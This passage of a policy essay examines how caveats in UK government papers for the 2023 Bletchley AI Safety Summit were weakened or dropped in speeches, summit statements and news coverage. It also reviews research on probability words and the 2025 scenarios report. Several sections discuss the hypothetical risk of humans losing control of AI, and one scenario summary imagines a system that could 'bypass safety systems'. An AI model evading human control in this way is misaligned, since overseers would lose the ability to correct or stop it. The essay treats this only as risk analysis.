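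### The same words in the other two papers

The discussion paper uses the same words without the scale. Annex A includes the scale near the end, under the PHIA's full name, but the main text does not explain that "highly likely" and similar phrases refer to it.

The discussion paper takes at least one judgement from Annex B, which it cites for the statement that frontier AI would "almost certainly" keep making it easier for less skilled attackers to do harm. The sentence in Annex B is about generative AI, which includes voice-cloning programs and small open models as well as the most advanced systems. Those cheaper tools may well matter more to an unskilled criminal. The discussion paper therefore applies the same probability to a different claim, and evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the other.

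The papers also give different impressions of automated hacking. The discussion paper says that developments in frontier AI "may result in" systems that carry out their own cyber attacks, but gives no date or range. In Annex B, officials judged that fully automated hacking was unlikely by 2025. This was more useful information, but most people would have read the discussion paper rather than the annex.

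### How readers understand probability words

The scale comes at the end of Annex B, so a reader sees "unlikely" several pages before learning what it means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar scale, in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. Experiments on the IPCC's scale suggest that defining the words so far from where they are used works badly.

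David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some also had the IPCC's table of what its probability words mean, and others read versions with the numerical range next to the probability word.

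People consistently took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so "very likely" sounded less likely and "very unlikely" more likely. Their answers also varied widely, partly according to their views on climate change. When the numbers were in the sentence, readers distinguished better between the terms, agreed more with each other, and came closer to the official meanings, whatever their political or environmental views. Budescu and other colleagues repeated the comparison in a 2014 study, with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers who had the table available still interpreted the words as closer to 50% than intended, and putting numbers beside the words helped in every sample.

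Annex B was a public document for an international summit, and many of its readers were probably seeing the scale for the first time. If they behaved like Budescu's volunteers, they would have read "almost certain" as less likely than the paper meant, and "highly unlikely" as more than a 10–20% chance. The comparison is imperfect, because the volunteers were members of the public reading about the climate, and ministers who regularly receive intelligence reports may know the yardstick well. The UK's bands are also narrower than the IPCC's open-ended ones.

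Defence Intelligence says that its probability terms match the average reader's understanding and that academic research informed them. Experiments published in 2015 give some reason for doubt. Researchers set the range for each probability word based on how people used it, and readers understood the resulting scales better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council or Defence Intelligence. The British scale they tested may have been an earlier version of the one in Annex B.

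Dhami (2018) found that analysts use a wide variety of phrases for uncertainty, leave out some of the official terms, and may use others differently from their official meaning. A scale at the back of a document can correct for that only if the writers used it while drafting, and Annex B has no statement that they did. Writing "unlikely (25–35%)" at each judgement would have made officials commit to the range and let readers see it.

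## What ministers, the summit and the press said

Far more people heard about the discussion paper and its annexes than read them. They heard through a press release, the prime minister's speeches, statements from the summit and the news, so they would learn of a caveat only if ministers, officials or reporters repeated it there.

Seven official texts came out around the summit. The UK Government announced the papers in a press release on 26 October 2023, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented them to the public at the Royal Society the same day (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Delegates spent that day at eight roundtables, and *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023) lists the main points from each. The Chair's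 Summary of the whole event followed on 2 November, the day Sunak made his closing remarks (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) sets out the plan for a new state body to test advanced models.

Sunak spoke for his government, while the roundtable summaries record discussions among ministers, researchers and company representatives. The UK published the summaries as host of the summit, not as its own policy, so any difference between them and the papers may reflect what the participants thought.

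The table tracks six caveats from the papers across the seven texts. "Dropped" means that a text either makes the claim without its caveat or omits both.

| Caveat in the papers | Kept or strengthened | Weakened | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many experts think an existential threat highly unlikely | Sunak, 26 October: "some experts think it will never happen at all" | Press release: "a range of views"; roundtables: "an active discussion"; Institute paper: "more contentious and polarising" | Declaration; Chair's Summary; Sunak, 2 November |
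| It is unclear whether models add anything to web search for weapons work | none | Institute paper: will test whether models "meaningfully lower barriers" | Press release: "to design bioweapons"; Sunak, 26 October: "could make it easier"; roundtables: "slightly easier"; the other three |
| Nobody can predict specific new abilities | Sunak, 26 October: developers "don't always fully understand"; Declaration: "hard to predict"; roundtables: "we will continue to be surprised"; Institute paper: "minimise surprise" | Press release: "key uncertainties"; Chair's Summary: "leaps in capability" | Sunak, 2 November |
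| There are five alternative futures, not one | Press release: "a range of potential scenarios" | none | the other six |
| GO-Science left out favourable futures on purpose | none | none | all seven |
| Neglecting present harms for unpredictable ones would be inefficient | Roundtables: "an existential threat to democracy"; Chair's Summary: "not mutually exclusive"; Institute paper: "harms to people today" | Press release: "will also include discussions"; Sunak, 26 October: "all the risks, from social harms"; Declaration: "critically important"; Sunak, 2 November: "everything from social harms" | none |

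The table covers six caveats in seven texts, which gives 42 entries. The caveat appears at full strength or stronger in nine of them, appears in weaker form in ten and is missing from 23. Thirteen of the 23 omissions concern the two caveats about scenarios. Another reader might move a few entries to a neighbouring column, but the rows differ too much for that to change the overall pattern.

### Doubts about existential risk

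Sunak's speech of 26 October conveyed the doubts about existential risk better than any of the other texts. GO-Science had written in Annex A that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. Sunak placed the loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", described a real debate in which some experts thought it would never happen, and said people didn't need to lose sleep over it. His "never" is stronger than GO-Science's "highly unlikely", though he attributed it to "some" experts rather than "many". He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious, much as officials had argued for more research "regardless of likelihood".

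Sunak said leaders had a responsibility to take the risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers were warning of them. He didn't repeat GO-Science's caveat that commercial interests influence such statements. He went on to say that nobody should rely on the companies "marking their own homework" on safety, but he applied this concern about their conflict of interest only to their tests, not to their warnings.

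Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Its summary repeats, almost word for word, GO-Science's sentence about insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. In the PDF of Annex A, the UK government's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), the next sentence says that many experts see this as highly unlikely. The roundtable summary leaves that out and says instead that AI researchers are actively discussing the question.

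The summary is more alarming in some respects, but it also states that current models pose no existential risk and that it is unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that substantially evade human control. The next bullet point nevertheless suggests greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause", in the near term. A pause would cost far more than a research programme, so a minister considering one has more need to know how likely the danger is.

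The Declaration made a more modest claim and so had less need of the caveat. It mentioned "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and unintended problems of control, but not extinction or an existential threat. An attack that killed thousands of people would count as catastrophic harm. The next day Sunak listed risks up to "losing control of AI completely" and told the summit that its members had agreed a statement on "the nature of all those risks". This time he did not mention any doubt among experts.

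It was also unclear how much the governments had agreed on. In a press release on 1 November, the UK government (2023) said the Declaration had established a shared understanding of the risks and opportunities. In the Chair's Summary a day later, it said the Declaration recognised "a shared consensus", but also reported that participants saw an urgent need to establish one and that understanding of frontier AI was "fragmented and incomplete". These statements are compatible if the consensus was only that frontier AI carries serious risks. The 28 governments could also agree that a risk deserved attention while the researchers advising them disagreed about whether it was real.

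### Weapons and web search

None of the seven texts repeats the discussion paper's point that studies had not yet compared how much frontier models and web search help people make biological or chemical weapons.

Sunak said that if governments got this wrong, AI could make such weapons easier to build. That is fair to the discussion paper, since "could" leaves room for doubt and officials did expect near-future systems to increase the danger. But he presented the claim as part of the reports' "stark warning" without mentioning that the same reports gave a reason for doubt.

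The roundtable on misuse went further than officials, who had described the question as untested. According to its summary, GPT-4 and its equivalents, which were already on sale, "make it slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons.

The discussion paper is partly to blame because it is inconsistent on this. The UK Government wrote elsewhere in it that frontier AI would "almost certainly continue to lower" the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, and "continue" implies it already was. Officials supported this with examples from hacking, such as computer viruses that change over time to avoid detection, and users of criminal forums who claimed that ChatGPT helped them recreate malware. For biology and chemistry, they wrote only that the impact of current systems was "still limited", which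 could mean small or close to nothing. The roundtable summary puts hacking and weapons in the same sentence, so the better evidence about hacking seems to support the claim about weapons too. Participants from AI companies may have known about unpublished tests, but the summary doesn't mention any.

The plan for the AI Safety Institute handles the gap in evidence best, because it makes filling that gap part of the Institute's job. It lists help with chemical weapons as a possible misuse without the caveat, but staff were to test whether models could "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". Testing this properly means comparing what attackers can do with and without the model.

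### Unpredictability as an argument

Officials had also written that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a model would gain from more compute and data. Public statements reflected this caveat much better. Sunak said that even the developers didn't always understand what their models might become capable of. The countries that agreed to the Declaration said the capabilities of frontier models were "hard to predict" because people did not fully understand them.

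The roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the statement stronger. Instead of saying only that advances can't be predicted, its summary predicts that people will "very likely" keep being surprised. "Very likely" is not a term on the UK's probability yardstick, and the summary has no scale of its own, so readers have to guess what probability it means.

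The UK government said the AI Safety Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

The caveat about unpredictable abilities may have lasted partly because almost everyone could use it. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand, and concluded that the UK should not rush to regulate. Participants at Yi Zeng's roundtable used the same uncertainty to argue for rigorous testing before release. Participants at the science roundtable, chaired by the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies. According to the Chair's Summary, some people at the summit suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until somebody proved it safe. The doubt about web search didn't support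 anyone's proposal. The amount of space each point received may also have mattered, since the discussion paper gives unpredictable abilities several paragraphs and a chart, and the comparison with web search one sentence at the end of a paragraph.

The UK Government was less careful in the Chair's Summary. It wrote that the capabilities of powerful AI systems "will only increase" and that developers would release considerably more powerful models the following year. Like the conclusion of the discussion paper, the summary replaces "likely" with "will", and it leaves out GO-Science's condition about data, compute, money and skills.

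Reassuring statements also left out caveats. In his closing remarks, Sunak said the summit had shown "the political will and the capability to control this technology". He may have meant government control rather than technical control. But officials had written in the discussion paper that preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals was an unsolved problem and that safety testing was an open challenge. In his first speech, Sunak promised the public "peace of mind" three times, but the plan for the Institute warned that its tests might not find the limits of a model's abilities and would not certify any system as safe.

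### The five futures

Only the press release mentions the scenarios, in half a sentence. It doesn't state that there are five, that GO-Science considered none of them a prediction, or that GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures because most of its experts thought policy intervention would be needed.

The last omission did little harm, because nobody retold the scenarios. Leaving out the discussion paper's caveat that officials had focused on evidence for risks mattered more, because listeners who heard only that the reports gave a "stark warning" couldn't allow for that focus. Sunak partly made up for this by saying that a speech about the opportunities would have been easier, but that he thought it was responsible to address people's fears. Much of his speech was still about the opportunities.

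The more serious omission from these texts was the range of possible futures. In one of GO-Science's scenarios, AI disappoints, and in 2030 systems still make mistakes and many businesses struggle to use them. The countries at Bletchley allowed for something like this when they called the rate of change "uncertain", but none of the other texts comes close. Sunak told the Royal Society that AI could help to achieve nuclear fusion and solve world hunger, and he ended the summit by quoting Stephen Hawking's remark that AI would probably be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. Either outcome would require the technology to work extremely well. GO-Science's scenarios mostly concern problems in between, such as large-scale fraud, job losses concentrated in a few industries, and a product that nobody can test properly.

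Sunak announced in the same speech that the government was investing almost £1 billion in a supercomputer. The value of that investment depends partly on how far AI improves, and GO-Science designed the scenarios to test decisions of this kind.

### Present harms

GO-Science, the UK government's science office, argued in Annex A that reducing today's harms was likely to be good preparation for some future ones, because people would learn which measures worked. It added in paragraph 82 that a focus on unpredictable future risks "at the expense of clear near-term risks" would be inefficient. Of the six caveats, only this one appears at least in part in every text, although nobody repeated the argument about efficiency.

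The roundtable on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, applied the strongest word in the debate to existing AI systems. According to its summary, they posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The next day, the Chair's Summary suggested that such risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat". It removed "existential" and added "may", so condensing a text doesn't always make its claims stronger.

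The Chair's Summary also reported that participants wanted present harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier. It said Sunak had already called for action on both in his speech of 26 October. The published text of the speech only loosely supports this. Sunak mentioned fraud and child sexual abuse, and promised that the new institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, but he did not discuss how to divide attention between them.

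In the Declaration, the countries affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. A paragraph later they wrote that understanding the risks of frontier AI was "especially urgent", which puts the emphasis back on those risks.

The Chair's Summary reports that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are not mutually exclusive. This is true but doesn't answer GO-Science's concern, because two programmes can both go ahead while competing for the same staff and money. The plan for the Institute goes further by including societal impacts among the four areas for its early evaluations, along with misuse, the security of AI systems and loss of control, but the list doesn't show how much effort each area would get.

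### Headlines and opening lines

Reporters had to shorten the texts again, especially in headlines, and four reports from well-known outlets show how differently they did it. The radio station LBC covered the first speech in *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), as did Heale (2023) for the political magazine the Spectator in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*. Landi's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* (2023) explained the discussion paper for readers of the Independent. James and Suleiman (2023) covered the Declaration for the news agency Reuters in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*.

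| Report | Headline | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|
| LBC, 26 October | AI safety should be a priority "alongside pandemics and war" | Sunak has said that reducing "the risk of extinction" should be a global priority |
| Heale, 26 October | Sunak "sounds the alarm" | Sunak seemed like "Dr Doom" at times and spoke of humanity "losing control of AI completely" |
| Landi, 26 October | A question about benefits and risks | Sunak has set out the government's "evaluation" of AI |
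| James and Suleiman, 1 November | Neutral: countries sign a declaration | The Declaration aims to increase cooperation on AI safety |

LBC's headline is milder than its article because it uses "AI safety" where the article has "extinction". The article's opening sentence attributes the call for a global priority to Sunak, who was reading out a statement by AI experts. The attribution is defensible because he plainly approved of the statement, but he immediately went on to say that people needn't lose sleep over the risk.

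Heale quoted Sunak's phrase about losing control but left out the start of the sentence, where Sunak called such cases the most unlikely. The omission makes the quotation sound like a forecast. But Heale accurately wrote that the "Dr Doom" label fitted only "at certain points".

Landi's headline puts the benefits first and has a neutral tone. But the Independent presented the discussion paper as the government's own evaluation, although officials had written that it didn't represent a policy position. The reporters' mistake was understandable, since Sunak had called the papers "our analysis".

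A headline also depends on which part of an event the reporter picks. LBC's *Sunak* (2023), published less than two hours before the station's story about pandemics and war, has a headline about jobs. Sunak said it was too simple to claim that AI would just take people's work. The remark isn't in the published speech, so he probably made it while answering questions that day.

The specialist press paraphrased the declaration more loosely. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) has a headline about a declaration of "AI's Danger" and opens by saying the countries all agreed that AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The countries had written that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Silicon UK replaced frontier models with AI in general and added that the risk was to humanity. Science Media Centre NZ's *AI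 Safety Summit in the UK* (2023) used almost the same sentence as Silicon UK to introduce comments from scientists, so the stronger version had spread to an organisation that helps journalists report science accurately.

The IET, a professional body for engineers, ran a headline saying that Sunak had warned of dangers to society without regulation, though he had said in the speech that the UK would not rush to regulate. The text of DailyAI's *UK report lists potential AI risks and doomsday scenarios* (2023), which begins with the good that AI might do, is closer to its source than the headline is. "Doomsday scenarios" more likely refers to the passages on losing control of AI than to GO-Science's five futures. It would be wrong as a description of those futures, because none of them ends in catastrophe.

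### What short texts can leave out

In defence of ministers and reporters, short texts have to omit things. Sunak's first speech is roughly 2,000 words long, too short to include the reservations of three papers and still hold an audience. The government had also published the papers by the time he spoke, so anyone could check them. A careful listener would understand from words such as "could" and "potential" that a claim is uncertain.

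This explains why speakers dropped some caveats, but not why they dropped these. Sunak took nine words to say that some experts thought a loss of control would never happen. He could have added in about as many that nobody knew whether AI helped weapon-makers more than a search engine did.

A fairer test is whether someone who read only the short text would believe something that the long paper contradicts or leaves open. Most of the omissions pass this test. The press release's "range of views" is vague but not misleading, and leaving out why there are no benign scenarios makes no difference to a reader who has never heard of the scenarios.

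The roundtable's statement on weapons misrepresents the discussion paper by asserting something the paper left open. Two omissions also change the meaning. The summary of the roundtable on loss of control leaves out the doubts about that risk, so it includes a proposal to consider a pause without indicating how probable the danger is. The summit's texts also leave out the scenario in which AI disappoints, so a delegate who relied on them would have had almost no reason to think that AI might stall.

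Sunak told his audience that the papers included an assessment by the UK's intelligence communities. The press release that morning had made the weaker claim that Annex B was a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments", and officials had also used published research and expert opinion. Changing who a document is attributed to can matter as much as leaving out a caveat, because audiences will probably trust a document more if they believe intelligence agencies wrote it.

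### The critics and the government's answers

Some specialists read the papers as more alarming than they were. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, said officials had made a "bold claim" that frontier AI might destroy humanity in pursuit of its own goals. Officials had called this hypothetical and hotly disputed. Armstrong also said his company had made substantial progress on the problem, which gave him a commercial interest in the danger sounding serious.

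Others thought the emphasis was wrong. The University of Oxford (2023) published reactions from its academics, one of whom wrote that killer robots were not high on their list of worries and that "hype is harmful". They listed disinformation, biased public services, cyberattacks and easier access to biochemical weapons as problems that differ in urgency and need different solutions, and warned against letting the big technology companies capture the discussion. They still called Bletchley "a good start" and gave the prime minister credit for it. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters made a sharper criticism, fearing that the leading developers gained from mystifying people outside the field. Her concern is close to GO-Science's warning about commercial incentives, which Sunak had left out.

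Campaigners made the strongest complaint about present harms. In an open letter to Sunak just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, called the summit a missed opportunity. They said it shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and gave too much attention to remote risks, when algorithms were already making unfair decisions about people's jobs and loans. The government's own scientists had published a milder form of this argument days earlier, in paragraph 82 of Annex A.

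Matthew Gill and Paul Shepley of the Institute for Government, a think tank, wrote in *Government* (2023) that the summit would focus on international risk and regulation, and that ministers also needed to prepare the country itself for change.

The Declaration also drew complaints that it was too mild. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about extinction, one commenter noted that the countries had stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover, but still thought the wording slightly better than expected and graded it "maybe B+". This reading is more accurate than Silicon UK's. The Declaration was milder than its admirers in government and the reporters covering it suggested.

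Critics also drew the opposite lesson about uncertainty to Sunak's. Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at Oxford, told the University of Oxford that the roundtable summaries strongly highlighted the need to regulate AI in the UK. Elena Simperl of King's College London was more positive. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, she welcomed shared principles for testing and monitoring AI, and asked for more attention to data, the gap between theory and practice, and public understanding of AI.

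The government had already said in its press release that the summit would discuss bias, crime and elections, and that other international bodies were working on other risks. In a statement to Parliament after the summit, it added that it had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in the UK beforehand. This responds to the charge of not listening, but consulting people before a meeting is different from inviting them, and only about 150 representatives attended.

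The term "frontier AI" also had critics. It was the developers' own term, and four of them had founded a Frontier Model Forum that July. It also directed attention to the newest general-purpose models, although older, simpler systems were causing much of the harm that campaigners described. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington, however, told the Science Media Centre NZ that he supported the focus. In its plan for the Institute, the UK government conceded that both "frontier AI" and "advanced AI" were "contested" and offered a working definition. It promised to define its terms more clearly before responding to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper. It also included narrow systems with a high potential for harm, as the summit had done.

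The government proposed a new report to address the disagreement among experts. Sunak had suggested an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in his first speech, and the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the countries at Bletchley would support the report and that Yoshua Bengio would lead it. According to the plan for the Institute, it would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Such a report can show how many experts hold each view and why, which neither the papers nor the summit had done. Bengio was one of the two scientists officials had cited as worried about the risks, so sceptics had reason to look closely at who else joined the writing group.

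## The full scenarios report of 2025

In October 2023, the UK government's scientists promised to publish the full version of their scenarios "shortly". It came out on 28 April 2025 as the 158-page Annex C. The government recorded the addition in one line of its update log and gave no reason there for the timing.

The report's cover is dated January 2024, but GO-Science later called it "the April 2024 report". Some of the text is older than either date. It places the UK's semiconductor strategy, launched in May 2023, in "this year", and it describes Sweden as about to join NATO, which happened in March 2024. If GO-Science did finish a new version in April 2024, perhaps to circulate inside government, it did not update these passages.

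The government doesn't seem to have explained the delay in public. In her foreword to the 2026 scenarios from GO-Science, Angela McLean gave the years of development and publication without comment. The general election of July 2024 may have contributed, as new ministers may have been in no hurry to publish the Sunak government's work. But the date on the cover is nearly six months before the election, so the change of government can't explain the whole delay.

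Careful editing doesn't explain it either, because the report still contains mistakes. One sentence about American investment rules breaks off after the word "but", the steps of one exercise are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, and several cross-references point to the wrong chapter.

### What the long version adds

The largest addition is a 46-page chapter on the evidence behind the five critical uncertainties, GO-Science's term for the factors it had picked as both important and hard to predict. GO-Science summarised research on each and ended many topics with open questions.

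| Critical uncertainty | Example of the evidence | A question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A Google DeepMind robot agent could generate its own training data | Will truly autonomous agents exist by 2030? |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Large firms earned 71% of UK AI revenue but made up 4% of AI firms | Can open models keep pace with closed ones? |
| Safety | In a 28-country survey in 2020, 62% of people opposed lethal autonomous weapons | Who should decide which values to build in? |
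| Level and distribution of use | Only 17% of UK adults said they could often or always tell when they were using AI | Will misuse or job losses cause a backlash? |
| Geopolitical context | Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for making the most advanced chips | Will supply disruptions hold back frontier AI? |

The questions show a policymaker what to watch, but they don't indicate how likely any answer is. GO-Science still used some probability words, such as "almost certain", but left out the yardstick that Annex A includes, so readers can't look up what those words mean.

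GO-Science also listed four changes that it expected in most plausible futures. Frontier models would improve, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more services would rely on machine learning. The list helps because readers of five different stories can't easily tell which features the writers took for granted. Alongside the prediction about companies, GO-Science claimed that the leading firms "would quickly be able to catch up" with any advance by open-source developers. It gave no source for this claim, but later used it as an example of an assumption that policymakers should question.

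At the other extreme, the report describes ten "wildcards", two for each uncertainty, which GO-Science considered possible but not likely by 2030. One is a superintelligence that improves itself, and another is a security breach that makes the leading company's models available to everyone. In a third, developers succeed in giving AI human values, and the system then points out that people treat pets and livestock by different standards.

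Each scenario gets seven or eight pages, which cover the events of 2025 that lead to it, its effects on society, the economy and the environment, and its implications for policy. The pages include charts of AI adoption across different groups and sectors. GO-Science explained that it had derived the figures in these charts from the stories and not from "any quantitative study". It also illustrated the report with AI-generated pictures and kept the faulty ones, including one in which experts sign a table, to show what the tools could not do.

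The report also has a four-page "vision of a positive AI future", in which AI raises productivity, takes over hospital paperwork, speeds up drug design, and gives people more free time. GO-Science attached caveats to several of the benefits. For instance, personalised public services would probably require more personal data, and driverless cars could increase congestion. But the vision lists benefits without a sequence of events leading to 2030, so policymakers can't compare it with the scenarios.

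GO-Science listed the report's limits on its sixth page, where most readers would see them. Experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios "swiftly" for the Bletchley summit, so "certain evidence or perspectives may have been missed". Some aspects "may also soon become dated", and the scenarios might not suit every policy question. These warnings were reasonable in January 2024, but by April 2025 the government had had more than a year to fix at least the first two problems.

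### Three exercises for policymakers

GO-Science recommended three ways to use the scenarios, all adapted from its general toolkit for thinking about the future.

In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the present, asking what would have to happen at each stage. They can write a new scenario or take the existing five and change only the parts the UK can influence. They then separate the steps they control from those they can only try to affect. The template has columns for "Now", "Next year", 2025, 2027 and 2030, so it only suits an exercise that starts in 2023.

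Stress-testing starts from a policy instead. Officials ask four questions about it in each scenario: what would help or hinder it, whether it would count as a success by 2030, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change now. GO-Science left the grid for the answers blank. For example, a department might want a law that makes the largest AI companies test new models before release.

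| Scenario | How the law might fare |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI: open-source developers release powerful agents | Badly, because the dangerous systems come from outside the large companies |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce: reliable narrow systems replace workers | It would make little difference, because the systems work as intended and the harm comes from lost jobs |
| AI "Wild West": many moderately capable systems, widespread crime | Poorly, because many suppliers are small or based in authoritarian states |
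| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge: one company claims to have built AGI | Best, though testers can't cover everything such a system might do |
| AI Disappoints: slow progress and patchy use | It would work, but there would be less for it to prevent |

The department would learn that its law depends on a few companies staying in control of the best models, and it might extend the law to anyone who adapts a model. The exercise helps less if the department must choose between a law that works well in one scenario and a weaker one that works in all five. That choice depends on how likely the scenarios are, which GO-Science didn't estimate. It told officials to ask how confident they were that they could bring about the one scenario in which a policy works, but left them to find the answer.

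The last exercise tests a plan against shocks, or wildcards. GO-Science distinguished policies that unexpectedly fail, trends that unexpectedly stop, and events that nobody expected. Officials pick a wildcard or invent one, ask whether it would make each scenario more or less likely, and then consider how well they could respond. This is a sensible addition, since people who have studied five scenarios may overlook other possibilities.

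### What 32 members of the public thought

GO-Science and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how ordinary people would react to the scenarios. Thinks chose 32 people with diverse demographics and opinions of AI and brought them together in three locations. GO-Science didn't name the locations or describe how Thinks recruited people, and it acknowledged that the study was smaller and faster than it would have liked.

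All participants attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online. At the first, they discussed what they already knew about AI and ranked safety, capability, use and constraints by importance. They then went through summaries of the five scenarios with other prompts, discussed the risks, benefits and plausibility of each, and ranked the four factors again. Facilitators explained that the scenarios assumed no new regulation and so concentrated on risks, and they repeated during the session that better futures were possible. At the second workshop, participants reviewed the researchers' findings and discussed who should do what.

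| Scenario | How plausible participants found it | Main worry | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible; some thought it was already starting | Accidents and misuse | Faster advances, for example in medicine |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the backlash; a few saw only "teething problems" | Job losses and inequality | Easier work, perhaps economic growth |
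| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government regulated badly | Fraud and large-scale misuse | Many everyday uses |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Mixed; some found it quite plausible given the pace of change | Loss of human autonomy | Advanced assistants, safer driverless cars |
| AI Disappoints | Divided; some recalled earlier hype, others expected society to keep pushing | Wasted resources | Avoiding the other scenarios' risks |

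Participants preferred the AI Disappoints scenario. One said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They agreed that safety mattered most, and that government and regulators were responsible for ensuring it and for protecting jobs. Some measures they supported, such as stopping companies from making staff redundant because of AI, went well beyond anything in the 2023 papers.

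The agreement on safety is not very informative, because Thinks defined a safer system as one that is more reliable, better understood and appropriately used, and it is hard to imagine anyone opposing that. Participants also ranked the factors for the second time just after reading five stories about what goes wrong without new rules. Their willingness to accept less capable AI in exchange for safety is more informative, because it involves giving something up.

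Participants found risks easier to imagine than benefits, which seemed harder to grasp or value. GO-Science admitted that the design of the scenarios had probably contributed to this, but pointed out that participants had expressed more concern than excitement even before they saw them. That is a fair defence, but in its own evidence chapter GO-Science cited surveys in which people were mostly curious about AI, about equally excited and worried, and broadly positive about a range of uses. Both results could be right, because the surveys were mostly about uses people could already picture, whereas the workshops were about 2030.

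The wording may have mattered as well. In the final report's summary of the Knife Edge scenario, the AI system may be "impossible to evaluate across all applications". In the summary beside the participants' views, it may be able to "bypass safety systems", which is more frightening. That summary is probably an earlier draft, and perhaps the one participants saw, because one of them worried that AI would "get smarter than you and can bypass security".

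The study had only 32 participants and no comparison group, so it can't settle how best to present several futures to lay readers. Bad outcomes dominated the discussion even though participants were told that the scenarios left out good ones on purpose. A cyber-attack on a hospital is easier to picture than the unnamed good outcomes in a disclaimer, so a report that wants readers to weigh benefits probably has to describe them just as concretely. Participants did respond to specific examples of benefits, such as new medicines, and several of those they mentioned came from the prompts. A written-out favourable scenario would have given them more to discuss than a reminder that one could exist.

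Some participants also treated a scenario as a forecast by calling it "inevitable". Others reasoned as GO-Science hoped, judging the Wild West scenario plausible if the government regulated badly. Asking what would have to happen for each scenario to come true might encourage more people to reason this way. The order could also have affected responses if participants read the scenarios as published, with the mildest last, after four frightening ones. A larger study could vary the order and show only some groups a favourable future.

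### Out of date on arrival

Annex C described the world of late 2023, and by the time it appeared much of the detail was wrong or stale.

| In the report | By 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| France would host the next AI summit | Summits in Seoul and Paris had both taken place |
| The EU had "proposed" an AI Act | The Act had been law since August 2024 |
| Visits to ChatGPT had fallen for three months in a row in 2023 | It had reached about 200 million weekly users by mid-2024 |
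| Only paying customers could use the leading tools | OpenAI had given free users limited access to GPT-4o since May 2024 |
| An open model might one day approach GPT-4 | DeepSeek's open R1 had come close to the stronger o1 |
| Agents could do only "relatively basic tasks" alone | METR had measured a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes |
| The US had rejoined the Paris climate agreement in 2021 | President Trump had ordered a second withdrawal |

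The scenarios had aged too. GO-Science had set the events leading to each one in 2025, and a third of that year was over when the report came out. One of those events, the worldwide marketing of cheap and capable AI from authoritarian states, closely resembled DeepSeek's success in January. In AI Disappoints, systems still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030, but o1 had made large gains on hard mathematics problems in 2024. The scenario's other obstacles, such as factual errors and companies' old computer systems, were still realistic.

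Yoshua Bengio's international report, which the UK had announced at the summit, was a better official source of current evidence. Its writers published an interim version in May 2024 and presented the full report in Paris in February 2025 (UK government, 2025). They started after GO-Science had done most of its research but finished publishing first. Annex C remained useful mainly for its questions and exercises, which date more slowly than statistics.

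### Recommendations that the scenarios don't contain

GO-Science wrote the scenarios "policy off", assuming no new action by the UK government. Some readers nevertheless took the report for a set of policy proposals. Digital Policy Alert, which runs a public database of digital regulation around the world, has an entry called *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, whose full title adds that the report includes "recommendations on dedicated governance structures". Two other entries cover recommendations on the conduct of dominant companies and on data protection. A fourth, *User rights recommendations in the AI 2030 Scenarios report*, lists the publication as a closed inquiry.

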